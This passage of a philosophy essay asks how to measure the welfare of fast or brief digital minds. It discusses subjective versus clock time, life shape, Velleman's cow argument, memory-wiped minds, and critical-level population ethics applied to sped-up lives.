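Delays that require work raise a further problem. Portmore imagines Bert, who holds down a button on his television remote for an hour a day for a year, a total of 365 hours or about fifteen days, in the justified belief that this is his only chance of getting something he badly wants. A fast mind who had to hold the button down for one clock hour would spend six subjective weeks on it. On the clock measure, though, she could give up no more in that hour than Bert could in one of his. That is hard to believe, which gives anyone who values redeemed sacrifices a reason to measure them in subjective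 time.

### How long is "long-term"?

Dorsey cares most about relations that form long-term projects. In a note, he finds it plausible that being long-term makes a project more valuable in itself, and suggests that a project which structures and unifies a life "over the long haul" has a special value that short-term aims lack. He adds that people can accept the rest of his view without this claim.

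If we measure a project's length by clock time, no project in a life at k = 1,000 can last more than 29 days. Simone's copy would then miss out on a good that Simone had, even if both gave an eighth of their lives to the same business. Measuring length in subjective time, or as a share of the whole life, avoids this.

| Project | Clock time | Subjective time | Share of an 80-year life | Events it connects |
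|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simone runs her business | 10 years | 10 years | 1/8 | Many |
| Her copy does so in a sped-up world | 3.7 days | 10 years | 1/8 | Just as many |
| Paul waits for one reply | 1 day | 2.7 years | 1/29 | Two |

Paul's wait shows that subjective time isn't enough either. If he sends a message and thinks no more about it until the answer comes, he hasn't spent nearly three years on a project. Dorsey's own definition gives a better result. He says a project is long-term when it unifies a significant number of events throughout someone's life, as wanting to be a tennis champion unifies years of practice and tournaments. The relevant measure seems to be how much of a life the project organises. Simone and her copy are equal by that measure, and a long wait for an answer adds almost nothing.

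The difference between subjective time and clock time could also cause disagreements about when to give up on a project. Kauppinen thinks that someone who has studied philosophy for twelve years may have good reason to prefer a job in philosophy to a slightly more satisfying life as a lifeguard, because otherwise those years would go to waste. If a fast mind had worked with human colleagues on a plan for twelve subjective years, less than five days would have passed for them. They might see no reason to continue, even though she had spent a large part of her life on it.

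### Does a good life need a story?

In "Against Narrativity", Galen Strawson denies that everyone experiences life as a story or ought to. He describes his own life as a series of episodes, and he thinks happy-go-lucky people who take things as they come have some of the best lives.

Kauppinen replies that a life can be coherent if earlier activities in fact inform later ones, even when the person never thinks of it as a story. He suggests that someone like Strawson could have such a life. He gives a similar answer to Jean-Paul Sartre, one of whose characters complains that there are no true stories, because people impose an order on events afterward. Kauppinen says that people set goals, meet obstacles and succeed or fail before anyone tells a story about it.

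In her essay for the National Humanities Center, Rosati answers that whether it is bad to think of our lives as stories depends on what this involves. She means stories that are true to the facts. Strawson thinks we should respond to bad circumstances by trying to change them, and she adds that a story in which we are in control may help us do that. This helps Paul less, because a true story about his dealings with humans would have to include how little he controls.

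Neither reply shows that a life of unconnected episodes lacks anything. Kauppinen thinks the professor who became a nurse could rightly regard her teaching years as partly wasted. But if she taught well and enjoyed it, Strawson could say those years were good enough without leading to anything. Kauppinen can agree that her life may be very good overall, because he counts happiness as well as meaning. He and Strawson would still disagree about whether Paul lacks anything that Nora has.

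In *Against Seizing the Day*, Kauppinen responds to a different worry, Kieran Setiya's, that people who live for their projects have to find something else to live for whenever they complete one. Setiya therefore recommends activities with no end point, such as going for a walk or thinking. Kauppinen regards our ability to aim at the distant future as the key to human achievement, and on his view of coherence, finishing one project can make the next one possible. But activities without an end point would suit Paul well, because he can listen to music without waiting for anyone. If they can give a life as much meaning as projects do, being alone in a slow world is less bad for him than Kauppinen's theory implies.

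Camp, in *Stories and Selves*, objects that the meaning of an event in a story depends on what it contributes to the ending, so people who understand themselves through life stories are hostage to how things end. An example from Portmore shows how harsh this can be. Dr Smith gives up time with her family and professional recognition to search for a cure for Alzheimer's disease. She finds one, but collapses on her way to publish it, and a stranger who objects to her use of fetal stem cells destroys her notes. Portmore concludes that nothing redeemed her sacrifices, because her goal was to cure people.

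A fast mind in a slow world would normally die before learning how things turned out. If she spent her life on a medical discovery, humans would need years to test it, but she would be dead within a month. Kauppinen accepts that luck affects how meaningful a life is, and that events after someone's death can too. But the fast mind could also choose goals she can reach while alive. Portmore imagines prisoners of war who risk their lives to build a bridge, only for their own side to destroy it as soon as they finish. If they built it to feel like human beings rather than caged animals, their work was not in vain.

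## Brief lives and minds that cannot grasp their life as a whole

Nora and Paul each had eighty subjective years to make plans and find out whether they worked. A mind might instead exist for a single subjective hour, or run for years and remember almost none of it. Nearly all the examples that make the shape of a life seem important are about people with long lives and working memories, so we may learn little from them about minds like these.

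### A life from Friday to Sunday

Dorsey thinks it makes no difference whether a weekend has the good evening first and the hangover afterwards, as in his Lost Weekend, or the hangover first, as in his Found Weekend. He thinks it would be ad hoc to reply that shape matters only in whole lives, and he answers anyone who does with the example of people who exist only from Friday to Sunday. A referee compared such a life to three pages of a novel. But the weekend people aren't missing any other days, so their lives are more like a complete three-page story than like pages torn from a book, which lack the rest of the plot.

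Frances Kamm suggests that decline might be bad even in a short life because it shows how easily we can lose what we have. If a life ends at its high point, only death takes the good away. Dorsey answers that this reason would also count in favour of the Found Weekend for someone who was going to die on Monday, which he finds no more plausible.

Another objection is that the two weekends contain the same events, shifted by a day, because the Found Weekend really begins with the drinking on Thursday night that causes Friday's hangover. Dorsey replies that he is judging only the days from Friday to Sunday, and that anyone who values a rise for its own sake must value it in any stretch of time. But Thursday is a bigger problem when the weekend is the whole life, because someone who comes into existence on Friday morning with a hangover has never had a drink. She causes her own bad day in the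 Lost life but not in the Found life, so the lives differ in more than order. Giving both people a passing virus instead of a hangover removes this difference, but it is still hard to see why either life should be better.

Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen pointed out to Dorsey that even a lost weekend has a story, namely that of a lost weekend. Dorsey agrees, but says that people who value relations between events can use their judgments about cases to decide which relations matter, whereas people who value a rise in welfare have to prefer the Found Weekend. He calls this a modest advantage, and it is modest partly because a theory that counts only the relations that fit our judgments does little to explain those judgments.

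Glasgow, who prefers the Found Weekend, thinks that even very small or brief gains and losses make a difference, though it can be too slight to notice. This makes his view easier to believe, but the loss in the Lost Weekend is brief but not small. If the three days are at levels 60, −10 and 10, Dorsey falls 50 levels, while the person in Temkin's declining life falls 80 over a century. If the badness of a loss depended only on its size, the weekend's loss would be five-eighths as bad as the century's. To make it negligible, Glasgow would have to say that a loss matters less when it happens within a short period, and he would then need to explain what makes a period short.

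### Little experience or little time

Dorsey's weekend people live for little clock time and have little experience, so the example can't show which of these makes order unimportant. Changing the speed of experience separates the two, because it changes how much someone experiences in the same clock time.

| Life | Clock time | Subjective time |
|---|---|---|
| A weekend person at human speed | 3 days | 3 days |
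| A weekend person at k = 1/10,000 | 82 years | 3 days |
| A person who lives from Friday to Sunday at k = 10,000 | 3 days | 82 years |
| A person with an ordinary lifespan | 82 years | 82 years |

The person who runs at k = 10,000 has time to grow up, choose a career and later regret the choice. Dorsey's example gives no reason to think that the order of events is unimportant in her life, because his weekend people experience little more than a party and a hangover.

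The slowed weekend is a better test of whether clock length matters. Each of its days takes 27 years by the clock, but the weekend feels ordinary to the person living through it. If a shape mattered more because it took longer by the clock, it would now matter a great deal whether the hangover came first. But anyone who thought the order unimportant at human speed has no new reason to care about it. Someone who measures welfare by the clock can say that 27 years of hangover is very bad, but the amount of hangover is the same in either order.

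The amount of experience isn't the whole answer either. The people on Dorsey's pleasure machines have a lifetime of experience, yet an upward trend seems to do them no good. A very brief life can still contain events that depend on one another. Suppose one of Hanson's spurs, the copies that exist for a single task, spends forty minutes on false leads and then finds the error it was looking for. Another solves an easy puzzle at once and then spends forty minutes failing at a harder one. Only the first spur's long effort ends in success. The search unifies most of that spur's existence, so it seems to meet Dorsey's definition of a long-term project, even though it lasts less than an hour.

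### Velleman's cow

The weekend people can at least look back on Friday when they get to Sunday. At the end of *Well-Being and Time*, Velleman considers creatures that he thinks can't take in their lives in this way, and argues that they have no lifetime welfare at all. His example is a cow:

1. A cow can't conceive of itself as an individual that persists through time.
2. It can't care about what it can't conceive, so it can't care which sequence of good and bad moments it has.
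3. Nothing can be good in itself for a creature that lacks even the capacity to care about it.
4. So no sequence of moments is better or worse for the cow than any other.
5. So the cow's good moments don't add up to anything, not even to zero.

Velleman accepts that a cow can do well or badly at a given moment. But he thinks death can't harm it, because a dead cow isn't badly off at any moment, and a cow has no lifetime total of welfare that death could reduce. This view would explain why killing an animal seems so different from killing a person, which he counts in its favour.

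One could reply that a sequence is made up of moments, and the cow can care about each of them as it comes. Velleman answers that we would still need a rule for combining their values. If we say that two equally good moments are twice as good as one, we assume that the second adds as much value as the first, whereas a second egg roll, for example, adds less. He regards any such rule as a further claim about what is good for the cow, and he finds nothing in the cow's point of view to support one rule over another.

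Velleman also considers asking what a more intelligent version of the cow would want on the ordinary cow's behalf. He thinks the intelligent cow would realise that the ordinary one can't want sequences of benefits, and so wouldn't bother wanting it to want them.

If he is right, a cow's life has no value V as a whole, so the puzzle about speed doesn't arise for cows. A simulated cow's life at k = 1,000 is worth neither V nor V/k.

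### Bradley's two futures

Bradley, in *Is Death Bad for a Cow?*, restates a critique from his 2009 book *Well-Being and Death*. He asks us to compare a future in which people torture a cow constantly until it dies with one in which it is happy and free. Velleman has to say that neither future is better for the cow, though the second has better moments. Bradley thinks that even if we don't know exactly how to combine a cow's moments, a rule that treats constant torture and constant happiness as equal is clearly wrong.

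Velleman could make a small concession and say that one future is better than another when it is better at every moment. He could then condemn the torture without adding anything up. He could also keep his conclusion about death, because the extra moments in a longer life have no counterparts in a shorter one to be compared with.

But a vet who painlessly kills a cow to spare it a month of agony surely does the cow some good, which would be impossible if death couldn't affect how well a cow's life goes. Velleman might say that the vet prevents many moments that would each have been bad for the cow at the time. A slaughterhouse, though, prevents many moments that would each have been good, and it is hard to see how he could count the prevented moments in one case and ignore them in the other.

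Bradley rejects the third step of the argument and suggests a weaker principle. Some things get their value entirely from their parts. If every child in a class is happy, it is good that the class is happy, even though a class can't care about anything and each child may care only about himself. Other things, such as a story of redemption, have a value that depends on how the parts fit together. Perhaps only someone who can care about a whole life can benefit from the second kind of value, but the first kind doesn't require this. So a cow can have a good life because it has many good moments, even if it can't benefit from a good life story.

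It seems right to keep this much of Velleman's principle and no more. This doesn't fully meet his demand for a rule. The two futures show that some rules are wrong, and the vet example shows that length matters, but we can't work out from either how many hours of grazing make up for an hour of pain. Additivists face the same question about people, though, and nobody concludes from it that a person's pains and pleasures add up to nothing.

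### What cows can think about

Bradley also doubts the first step. Improbable Research's *Is Death Bad for a Cow?* (2015), a blog post about his talks on the subject, quotes his 2009 book: "One may wonder where Velleman gets his information about cows." A cow that sees grass on a hill and walks over to eat it seems to want something in its future. Bradley also mentions a cow that jumped a fence on the way to slaughter and ran a long way. He takes this as some evidence that it wanted to live, though he does not base his argument on what cows are like.

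The evidence about cows' minds is disputed. Marino and Allen (2017), in *The Psychology of Cows*, reviewed research on cow behaviour and found cows more mentally and emotionally complex than most people assume. Hill (2017), in *The Psychology of Cows?*, accused them of over-interpretation and of treating cows as persons. Even a clever, sociable cow might not think of itself as having a life. Wanting the grass on a hill requires looking ahead only a few minutes, while caring how one's life goes over the years requires much more.

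Kauppinen takes a position between Velleman's and the view that a rising life is always better. He thinks most animals' lives consist of isolated pursuits, such as finding food or protecting their young. On his view, a dog with an unhappy puppyhood and a joyous adulthood is no better off than one with the reverse, if both get the same total satisfaction. He accepts that the dog's satisfactions add up but denies that their order matters. He thinks shape starts to matter when a creature adopts long-range goals.

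Being able to survey a whole life doesn't guarantee that order matters either. *It's Not the Slope that Matters* discusses the narrator of Ted Chiang's "Story of Your Life", who knows her future as well as her past. For the sake of the good things along the way, she chooses a path she knows will end in tragedy. She understands her life as a whole far better than we understand ours, and she is less concerned than we are about how it ends.

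### A life with no story

Velleman makes an exception for someone who is semiconscious from birth to death, allowing us to add up that person's moments, but this fits badly with what he says about the cow. If the person spends eighty years at level −1, the life is worth −80 level-years, while a cow that felt the same for as long would have a life with no value, good or bad.

The difference can't lie in what the person and the cow think about their lives, since neither thinks about their life at all. Velleman could say that the person, unlike the cow, has "the bare capacity, the equipment" to care about a life under other conditions. But it would be strange if abilities the person never uses made eighty years of discomfort add up.

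Velleman's principle has even stranger implications for software. Suppose engineers run a program that has a module for thinking about its own past and future, but leave the module switched off. They then delete the module and run the program again. The program goes through exactly the same steps both times and, we may assume, has the same experiences. Yet on the principle, its pains may add up in the first run but do not in the second. This is implausible, because deleting code that never ran should not reduce suffering.

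Velleman's main argument also seems to favour adding up the cow's moments. The semiconscious life is an exception because it has almost no story in which events could change one another's meaning. If a cow's life has no story either, it ought to be an exception too. Velleman could give up his conclusion about the cow without weakening his case about human lives.

### How long is a moment?

Schechtman (2022), in *The View from everywhere*, agrees with Velleman that people don't see their lives from a single perspective, but she thinks there are many more perspectives than the two he describes. She doubts that he means "moment" literally, because it isn't clear that anyone could have a desire in an instant, let alone satisfy it. When people choose the present over the long term, they choose things like a third cocktail, or a walk in the woods instead of an important meeting. An afternoon can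 count as the present compared with a month, and as the long term compared with the next ten minutes.

Schechtman grants Velleman's claims about cows for the sake of argument, but her point about moments makes them harder to defend. If nothing good can happen to a cow in an instant, each of its good moments is already a short sequence. Suppose a mouthful of clover gives the cow ten seconds of pleasure. The earlier and later parts of that pleasure have to combine into something good for the cow, although it never thinks of itself as lasting ten seconds. If they can combine over ten seconds, we need a reason why they can't over ten minutes.

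Velleman might answer that the cow can take in ten seconds, but not ten minutes, as a single present. That is a reasonable line to draw, but it makes the limit a matter of degree. A creature that can keep an afternoon in mind might have good and bad afternoons, in the sense that their order and structure matter to it, without having a good or bad year. The limit would also shift with speed. At k = 1,000, a mind that can plan a day ahead can plan 86 seconds ahead by the clock, which covers as much of its life as a day's plan would at human speed.

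Schechtman also thinks the present feels different to people because they know they are living a single, finite life. Part of the pleasure of playing a game when you should be working is that you aren't working. She allows for exceptions, perhaps under certain drugs or in deep meditation. If she is right, a brief life differs from an equally short part of a long one. An hour of routine work may be mildly pleasant for someone who will go home afterwards, and quite different for a spur who knows they will live only for that hour.

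### Minds that run briefly and forget

Such a spur lives only briefly, but unlike Velleman's cow, it can grasp its life as a whole, perhaps more easily than we can grasp ours. It has the memories of the mind it was copied from, understands what is happening to it and can care how its hour goes. This is true even if the engineers erase it at the end of the hour.

A mind that keeps forgetting is a harder case. Suppose one runs for a day at k = 1,000, which gives it 24,000 subjective hours, and engineers wipe its memory after each one. It stays at level +5 throughout. How much welfare anyone gets depends on who the subject is, as well as on the measure of time.

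| Who has the welfare? | In subjective time | In clock time |
|---|---|---|
| One subject, whose hours add up | 120,000 level-hours | 120 level-hours |
| One subject, for whom nothing adds up beyond an hour | 5 level-hours in each hour, with no total | 0.005 level-hours in each hour, with no total |
| A new subject after each wipe | 5 level-hours for each subject | 0.005 level-hours for each subject |

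The middle row applies Velleman's principle to a mind that can't think about any period longer than the current hour. Bradley's two futures count against the principle here too. If the mind were in agony all day, it would be odd to say that stopping the agony after the first hour spared it nothing. Mogensen's memoryless mind raises the same issue over a shorter time, since his argument assumes that two seconds of pain are worse than one for a subject that can't tell how long it has been in pain.

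In a note, Bradley mentions an idea that would lead to the bottom row. If a cow can't conceive of its life as a whole, perhaps there is no lasting cow, only a series of new individuals that each exist for an instant. He doesn't evaluate this idea, because he doesn't think Velleman believes it. The idea is more plausible for a mind that engineers wipe every hour, because each wipe is a definite break. But suppose a mind always remembers the last ten minutes and nothing earlier. At 12:10 it remembers 12:05, and at 12:05 it remembered 12:00. Any division of this mind into separate subjects would separate moments that memory connects. So a mind that forgets gradually is more plausibly one subject than a mind that forgets all at once, even if it never remembers more than ten minutes. This doesn't settle whether many brief lives can be worth as much as one long life.

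Philosophers also disagree about what the mind loses if the engineers shut it down early. Bradley describes a theory of Jeff McMahan's on which the badness of a death depends partly on how closely memories and desires would have linked the victim to the later self who would have enjoyed the goods that death prevented. On that theory, a shutdown five minutes before a wipe takes away little more than five minutes. Bradley himself thinks that death harms anyone it deprives of a better life, however weak those links are and even if the victim doesn't want to go on living. Someone tired of life might have formed and satisfied new desires within days, so dying before then would be a misfortune. A digital mind indifferent to shutdown could suffer the same misfortune, provided that the later desires would have been its own.

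The forgetful mind is a cleaner test of shape than the weekend. We can compare a day in which its level rises slowly from 1 to 9 with one in which it falls from 9 to 1. Nobody looks forward to the improvement or regrets the decline, so we can't be counting extra pleasure or disappointment, as Feldman suspects we do in ordinary cases. If gains are good in themselves, the rising day must be better, which is hard to believe. If memory is wiped every hour, a defender of gains could say that each hour has a new subject and that no subject gains much. This reply is much weaker if the mind forgets gradually. But the test doesn't show whether gains matter for minds that remember, and a defender might hold that a gain benefits only someone who can be aware of it.

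Some valuable relations between events can survive forgetting. Suppose the mind keeps a notebook that isn't erased with its memory, and spends all 24,000 hours on one mathematical proof, starting each hour where the notes leave off. Kauppinen requires that earlier efforts contribute to later success, and here they do, even though the mind remembers none of them. People with severe amnesia also rely on notes, and their friends don't usually think they become a new person whenever they forget. The mind could even think about its life as a whole without remembering it, because it could read in the notebook how long it had been working and hope to finish. Velleman's cow may be unable to think about its life this way even if it remembers yesterday.

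## Comparing populations of sped-up lives

If engineers wipe a mind's memory every subjective hour, its welfare may belong to one subject or to thousands in succession. Which it is matters to someone who first asks how good each life is, but someone who adds up all the welfare in the world gets the same total either way. Fast hardware makes the difference between these approaches important, because it could run an enormous number of lives, long or short, in very little clock time.

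### Moments first or lives first

Broome describes two routes to the value of a population. On the snapshot approach, we combine the welfare of everyone alive at each moment, and then combine the moments. On the people approach, we work out how good each person's life is, and then combine the lives. The two routes lead to the same total if both lifetime welfare and the value of the population are plain sums:

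Σᵢ ∫ wᵢ(t) dt = ∫ Σᵢ wᵢ(t) dt

Here wᵢ(t) is person i's welfare level at time t, and she adds nothing when she isn't alive. The routes can give different answers if a life is worth more or less than the sum of its moments, or if we transform the lifetime totals before adding them.

*Whole-Life Welfarism* (Bramble 2014) distinguishes two forms of welfarism, the view that something is good only if it is good for somebody. At-a-time welfarists think a good thing must make somebody better off at a particular time, while whole-life welfarists think it must make somebody's life better as a whole. Bramble accepts in this paper that momentary welfare exists, though he later came to doubt it, and argues that only lifetime welfare matters.

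One of Bramble's arguments is about death, which seems bad for people although there is no obvious time at which they are worse off for it. Bradley's solution is that the dead have a welfare level of zero, so death harms them at the times when they would otherwise have been living well. Bramble replies with the case of Rip, who has a wonderful childhood and a wonderful adulthood separated by a very long period of unconsciousness. If Rip was at level zero all that time, his average level was very low, yet it seems to have been very high. Bramble concludes that an unconscious or dead person has no welfare level at all, just as a radio with the volume at zero makes no sound. In his view, death is bad because it makes the whole life worse.

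Bramble's other argument starts from the judgment that one premature death is worse than any number of short, mild headaches. Yet if each headache is slightly bad, enough of them would seem to be worse than the death. Broome accepts that they would be, and thinks our intuitions about very large numbers are unreliable. Bramble instead says that one more mild headache makes nobody's life worse as a whole, and so isn't bad at all. He thinks even a hedonist can agree, by accepting that repeated pleasures and pains add nothing to a life, just as enlarging a painting in one drab colour makes it no more colourful.

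Very brief minds are a problem for this solution. Suppose engineers create a mind that has one mild headache and then ceases to exist. The headache is that mind's first and only experience, so it can't be discounted as one more headache in a longer life. If it makes the life slightly bad, a large enough number of such lives could be worse than a premature death. Bramble could accept this, or say that a life containing only a mild headache isn't bad for anyone. That is much harder to believe than that a headache in an ordinary life doesn't matter.

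### One hour on a fast computer

Suppose engineers can use a computer for one clock hour. It runs one mind at a time, at k = 701,280. They can run a single life of eighty subjective years, eighty lives of one year each, or 29,220 lives of one day each (counting leap days). Everyone is at level 50 throughout, and the people with short lives start as adults.

| What the engineers run | Clock length of each life | Total in subjective time (level-years) | Total in clock time (level-years) |
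|---|---|---|---|
| One 80-year life | 1 hour | 4,000 | 0.0057 |
| 80 one-year lives | 45 seconds | 4,000 | 0.0057 |
| 29,220 one-day lives | 0.12 seconds | 4,000 | 0.0057 |

Using subjective time instead of clock time greatly changes the totals but not the ranking. Anyone who adds up welfare both within and across lives must rank the three options as equally good. They must also rank 30,000 one-day lives, which total about 4,107 level-years in subjective time, above the 80-year life.

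The snapshot approach also gives a tie, since exactly one person exists at every moment of the hour, at level 50. We could try to break the tie by counting the length of a person's life as part of how well off she is at each moment. That would favour the 80-year life here, but it fails in an example from Broome. In a version adapted to computers, two processors run side by side. In the first option, both run two-year lives. In the second, one runs three-year lives and the other runs one-year lives. In both options, the lifespans of the two people alive at any moment add up to four years. But the second option divides every twelve years of experience among eight people instead of six, so the average life is shorter. Comparing snapshots doesn't reveal this difference because longer-lived people appear in more of them.

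In *Longevity*, MacLean (2024) sees no reason to think that a society with fewer people living longer lives is better than one with more people living shorter lives, and concludes that rich countries are not justified in spending health care money on extending the normal lifespan.

Holists can prefer the 80-year life because it has room for things that the shorter lives lack. In *Weighing Lives*, a review of Broome's book of the same name, Cullity (2005) gives the example of Nelson Mandela, whose life he thinks was better because Mandela triumphed over his years in prison on Robben Island. Someone who lives for eighty subjective years in an hour can do something like this, but someone who lives for one subjective day can't. If the story of the long life adds a tenth to its value, that life is worth 4,400 in subjective time, and the engineers should choose it unless the stories of the short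 lives add as much.

Valuing lives as wholes doesn't always favour long ones, though. If Bramble is right about repeated pleasures and every day brings the same few pleasures, the person who lives for eighty years gains almost nothing after the first day, while each of the 29,220 people who live for one day gets every pleasure for the first time. The engineers should then choose the one-day lives. Someone who finds this absurd has a reason to reject Bramble's claim, but can still be a whole-life welfarist.

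An additivist can say that we prefer the long life because we imagine somebody dying young in the other options. Arrhenius (2008), in *Life Extension versus Replacement*, examines a similar choice between five billion people who live for 200 years and two successive groups of five billion who live for 100. He suspects that many people who favour longer lives really object to making someone worse off when nobody else benefits. People who never come into existence don't miss out on anything. If this objection explains our preference, the engineers would do wrong by starting the 80-year life and deleting it after a day to make room for others. But if the three options involve entirely different people, nobody who lives for one day would have been better off had the engineers chosen differently.

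This explains some of our reactions well, and it weakens the case for the long life. Some of that case remains, because someone can still think it is better to create one person with a rich life than thousands of people whose lives end before they can finish anything.

### Critical levels

Some population ethicists believe that adding a person to the world makes it better only if her lifetime welfare is above a certain positive level. In *Population Ethics and the Value of Life*, Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2005) defend a family of such views. In the simplest, the value of a population is

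Σᵢ (Vᵢ − α)

where Vᵢ is person i's lifetime welfare and α is the critical level. Zero is still the level at which a life is neither good nor bad for the person who lives it. As Bykvist (2007) explains, Broome's theory also subtracts a critical level from the sum of momentary welfare in each life.

The main reason to make α positive is to avoid what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that for any population of people with excellent lives, a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living would be better. If α is zero, adding more people can always make up for lower welfare, but if α is positive, adding people whose lives are barely worth living makes things worse.

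Suppose α is 100 level-years, which someone at level 50 reaches in two years. In subjective time, the three options are then very far apart:

| What the engineers run | Value of each life after subtracting 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|
| One 80-year life | 3,900 | 3,900 |
| 80 one-year lives | −50 | −4,000 |
| 29,220 one-day lives | about −99.9 | about −2.9 million |

If the engineers divide the eighty years equally among n people, the total is 4,000 − 100n, which reaches zero at forty people with two years each. Running eighty one-year lives is therefore worse than leaving the computer off, even though each of those lives is good for the person living it.

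This doesn't mean the engineers should delete the one-year people. Someone who has lived half a year at level 50 has accumulated 25 level-years, so stopping her there would leave her contribution at −75 instead of −50. This is why Blackorby and colleagues stress that the critical level applies to lifetime welfare. In *The Axiomatic Approach to Population Ethics*, Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2001) warn that applying population principles to single periods can lead to recommendations to kill people whose lives are worth living. If we averaged welfare at each moment, for example, painlessly killing people below the average would count as an improvement.

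They also argue that people whom a choice doesn't affect should make no difference to it. If colonists on a distant planet lose all contact with Earth, they shouldn't need to know how many people live on Earth to decide what is best for themselves. Together with some more basic assumptions, this principle requires the critical level to be the same for every population. The engineers can therefore compare their options without counting all the humans who have ever lived, which they couldn't do if they wanted to maximise average welfare.

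### The price of a threshold

Critical levels favour long lives only because they favour fewer lives. As Arrhenius points out, they also favour concentrating suffering in fewer people. If everyone in the one-hour example is at −50, the single life comes to −4,100 and the eighty one-year lives to −12,000. One person suffering for eighty years would therefore count as better than eighty people suffering for one year each.

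Worse, the view implies that it can be better to create miserable people than happy ones, which Arrhenius calls the sadistic conclusion. One person who lives for seventy-seven years at −50 has a total of −3,850, or −3,950 after subtracting α. This is better than the −4,000 for eighty people who each have a pleasant year. Similarly, 700 people who are miserable for eighty years come to −2.87 million, which is better than the total for 29,220 people who each have a pleasant day. Blackorby and colleagues admit that every critical-level view with a positive α leads to the sadistic conclusion, but they still think such a view is better than the alternatives. The conclusion is a serious drawback for populations of very brief minds, since so many of their lives fall below the threshold.

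Broome tries to soften these results by treating the critical level as vague. On his view, as Cullity explains, one population is definitely better than another only if it is better at every level in the vague range. Suppose the range runs from 0 to 100. The 80-year life is then worth between 3,900 and 4,000, so running it is definitely better than leaving the computer off. The eighty one-year lives are together worth between −4,000 and 4,000, so running them is neither definitely better nor definitely worse than leaving it off.

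That becomes less plausible if the engineers also do some harm. Suppose running the one-year lives reduces an existing person's lifetime welfare by 1,000 level-years. The overall change is now between −5,000 and 3,000, so we can't say that it makes things worse. But it is strange that adding the short lives can cancel out a serious harm if adding them is neither good nor bad. Broome calls this problem greedy neutrality. A narrower range reduces the problem but makes the threshold harder to believe in.

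### Critical levels in clock time

If we measure welfare in clock time, even the 80-year life in the one-hour example is worth about 0.006 level-years to the person living it. After subtracting the threshold of 100, it counts for about −99.994. A one-hour life would have to be at level 876,600 to reach the threshold. An 80-year life at level 50 falls below the threshold once k exceeds 40 and the life takes less than two years.

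The combination leads to an extreme version of the sadistic conclusion. An ordinary human who spends eighty years at −50 counts for −4,100. Forty-two people who each live eighty happy years in an hour count for about −4,200. On this view, it would be better to create the miserable human than the forty-two happy people.

We might try to avoid this by lowering the critical level for fast minds. If α is 100 subjective level-years, it shrinks to about 0.00014 level-years by the clock at k = 701,280, and the 80-year life is comfortably above it. A defender of shape could similarly let the bonus for a rise shrink with speed. But lowering the critical level creates a problem, because it is supposed to be the same amount of lifetime welfare for everyone. Someone who lives for one year at level 50 at human speed has far more lifetime welfare by the clock than the fast person, but adding the human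 would make things worse and adding the fast person would make them better.

A defender of clock time does better to give up the positive critical level and accept the repugnant conclusion. The fast person's life then adds a little value. A compromise is to make the critical level vague, but then we can't say whether creating her is good or bad. Someone who is confident in a positive critical level and thinks a happy life of eighty subjective years is clearly worth creating should instead measure welfare in subjective time.

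*Intertemporal Population Ethics* (Blackorby, Donaldson and Bossert 1995) applies critical levels to populations whose members have different lifespans and birth dates. For ordinary humans, one calendar can record both when people live and how much life they have had. When people live at different speeds, we still need clock time to say when they live, but that doesn't mean it also measures how much welfare they get.

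### Shulman and Bostrom on digital minds

Shulman and Bostrom think that total well-being in the long run would be much greater if the world contained many digital minds that are very efficient at turning resources into well-being. The part of their argument that involves speed goes roughly like this:

1. Digital minds could be conscious, and their interests could matter at least as much as ours.
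2. With enough hardware, they could think thousands of times faster than humans.
3. Subjective time is the right measure of how much well-being they gain from living longer.
4. So money spent on hardware could buy a digital mind far more well-being than a human could get from the same money.
5. It would also be quick and cheap to copy digital minds.
6. So resources would produce far more well-being if they went to digital minds than if they went to humans.

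Someone who adds up welfare in clock time rejects the third step, so speed no longer supports the fourth. But speed is only one of nine ways Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds could be unusually efficient. Others include lower living costs and wishes that are trivially easy to satisfy, such as a wish for there to be at least fourteen stars.

Most of the argument still holds if minds can be copied. If Hanson is right that the cost of running a mind is roughly proportional to its speed, hardware that could run one mind at k = 1,000 could instead run about 1,000 minds at human speed, or a million at a thousandth of human speed. The table shows the welfare each option produces in one calendar year, with everyone at level 50.

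| Use of the same hardware | Total in subjective time (level-years) | Total in clock time (level-years) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 mind at k = 1,000 | 50,000 | 50 |
| 1,000 minds at k = 1 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| 1,000,000 minds at k = 0.001 | 50,000 | 50 million |

On the clock measure, digital minds could have even more welfare if they run slowly, so the measure does not show that they would have little. This is awkward for its defenders, because each of the million slow minds would have less than nine hours of experience in a year, and it is hard to believe that those hours, if pleasant, are a thousand times better than the same number of pleasant hours at human speed. Defenders could reply that there may be no experience while slow hardware sits idle between steps. But then speed may make much less difference to how much clock time a mind spends conscious, which also weakens the case for discounting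 fast minds.

Comparisons between humans and digital minds depend heavily on how fast we assume the digital minds run. Shulman and Bostrom suppose that the energy one human needs for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year. If those minds run at human speed and everyone is equally happy, the energy produces 120 times as much welfare in the digital minds, whether we measure by clock time or subjective time. If they run at k = 1,000 and the year is a subjective one, the ten lives last a total of 88 clock hours, compared with about 730 for the human. Measured by clock time, the human then gets about eight times as much welfare from the energy as the ten digital minds combined.

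Speed also plays a role in the argument that copying can't. Some people think we have reason to benefit existing people but not to create new ones. Copying does nothing for a mind that already exists, whereas running it faster could give it centuries of experience before its hardware wears out. Shulman and Bostrom therefore think speed matters especially on views that focus on existing people. This part of their case fails if clock time is the right measure, because a mind that runs faster until a fixed date has no more clock time than before.

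The forum post *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that Shulman and Bostrom seem to conflate the claim that a single digital mind could benefit more from resources than any human could with the claim that digital minds could outnumber humans. The one-hour example separates the two claims. In the first option, a single mind gets all 4,000 level-years, while in the last, no mind gets more than about 0.14. This makes no difference to the total for someone who adds up welfare across lives, but it can matter greatly to a holist.

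### Lives that digital minds would actually have

Holists can accept that speed multiplies welfare and still doubt that the total measures how good a digital population would be. Shulman and Bostrom expect that economic pressure could lead to obsolete minds being deleted often, and so to huge numbers of short lives. They think dying young might be a great loss to minds that could have lived much longer, and might give them a strong claim to more resources. A holist can add that these short lives may be worth less than the sum of their moments. On a critical-level view, digital minds could have most of the world's welfare and still make the world worse if most of their lives fell below the critical level.

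Copying raises another difficulty because, as Shulman and Bostrom allow in a note, an exact copy of a mind may be either a new person or another instance of the same one. If all the copies of Simone are the same person, and Bramble is right about repeated pleasures, then running her happy life a million times is no better for her than running it once. If they are different people, each has her own life, and Bramble has no reason to leave any of them out of the count.

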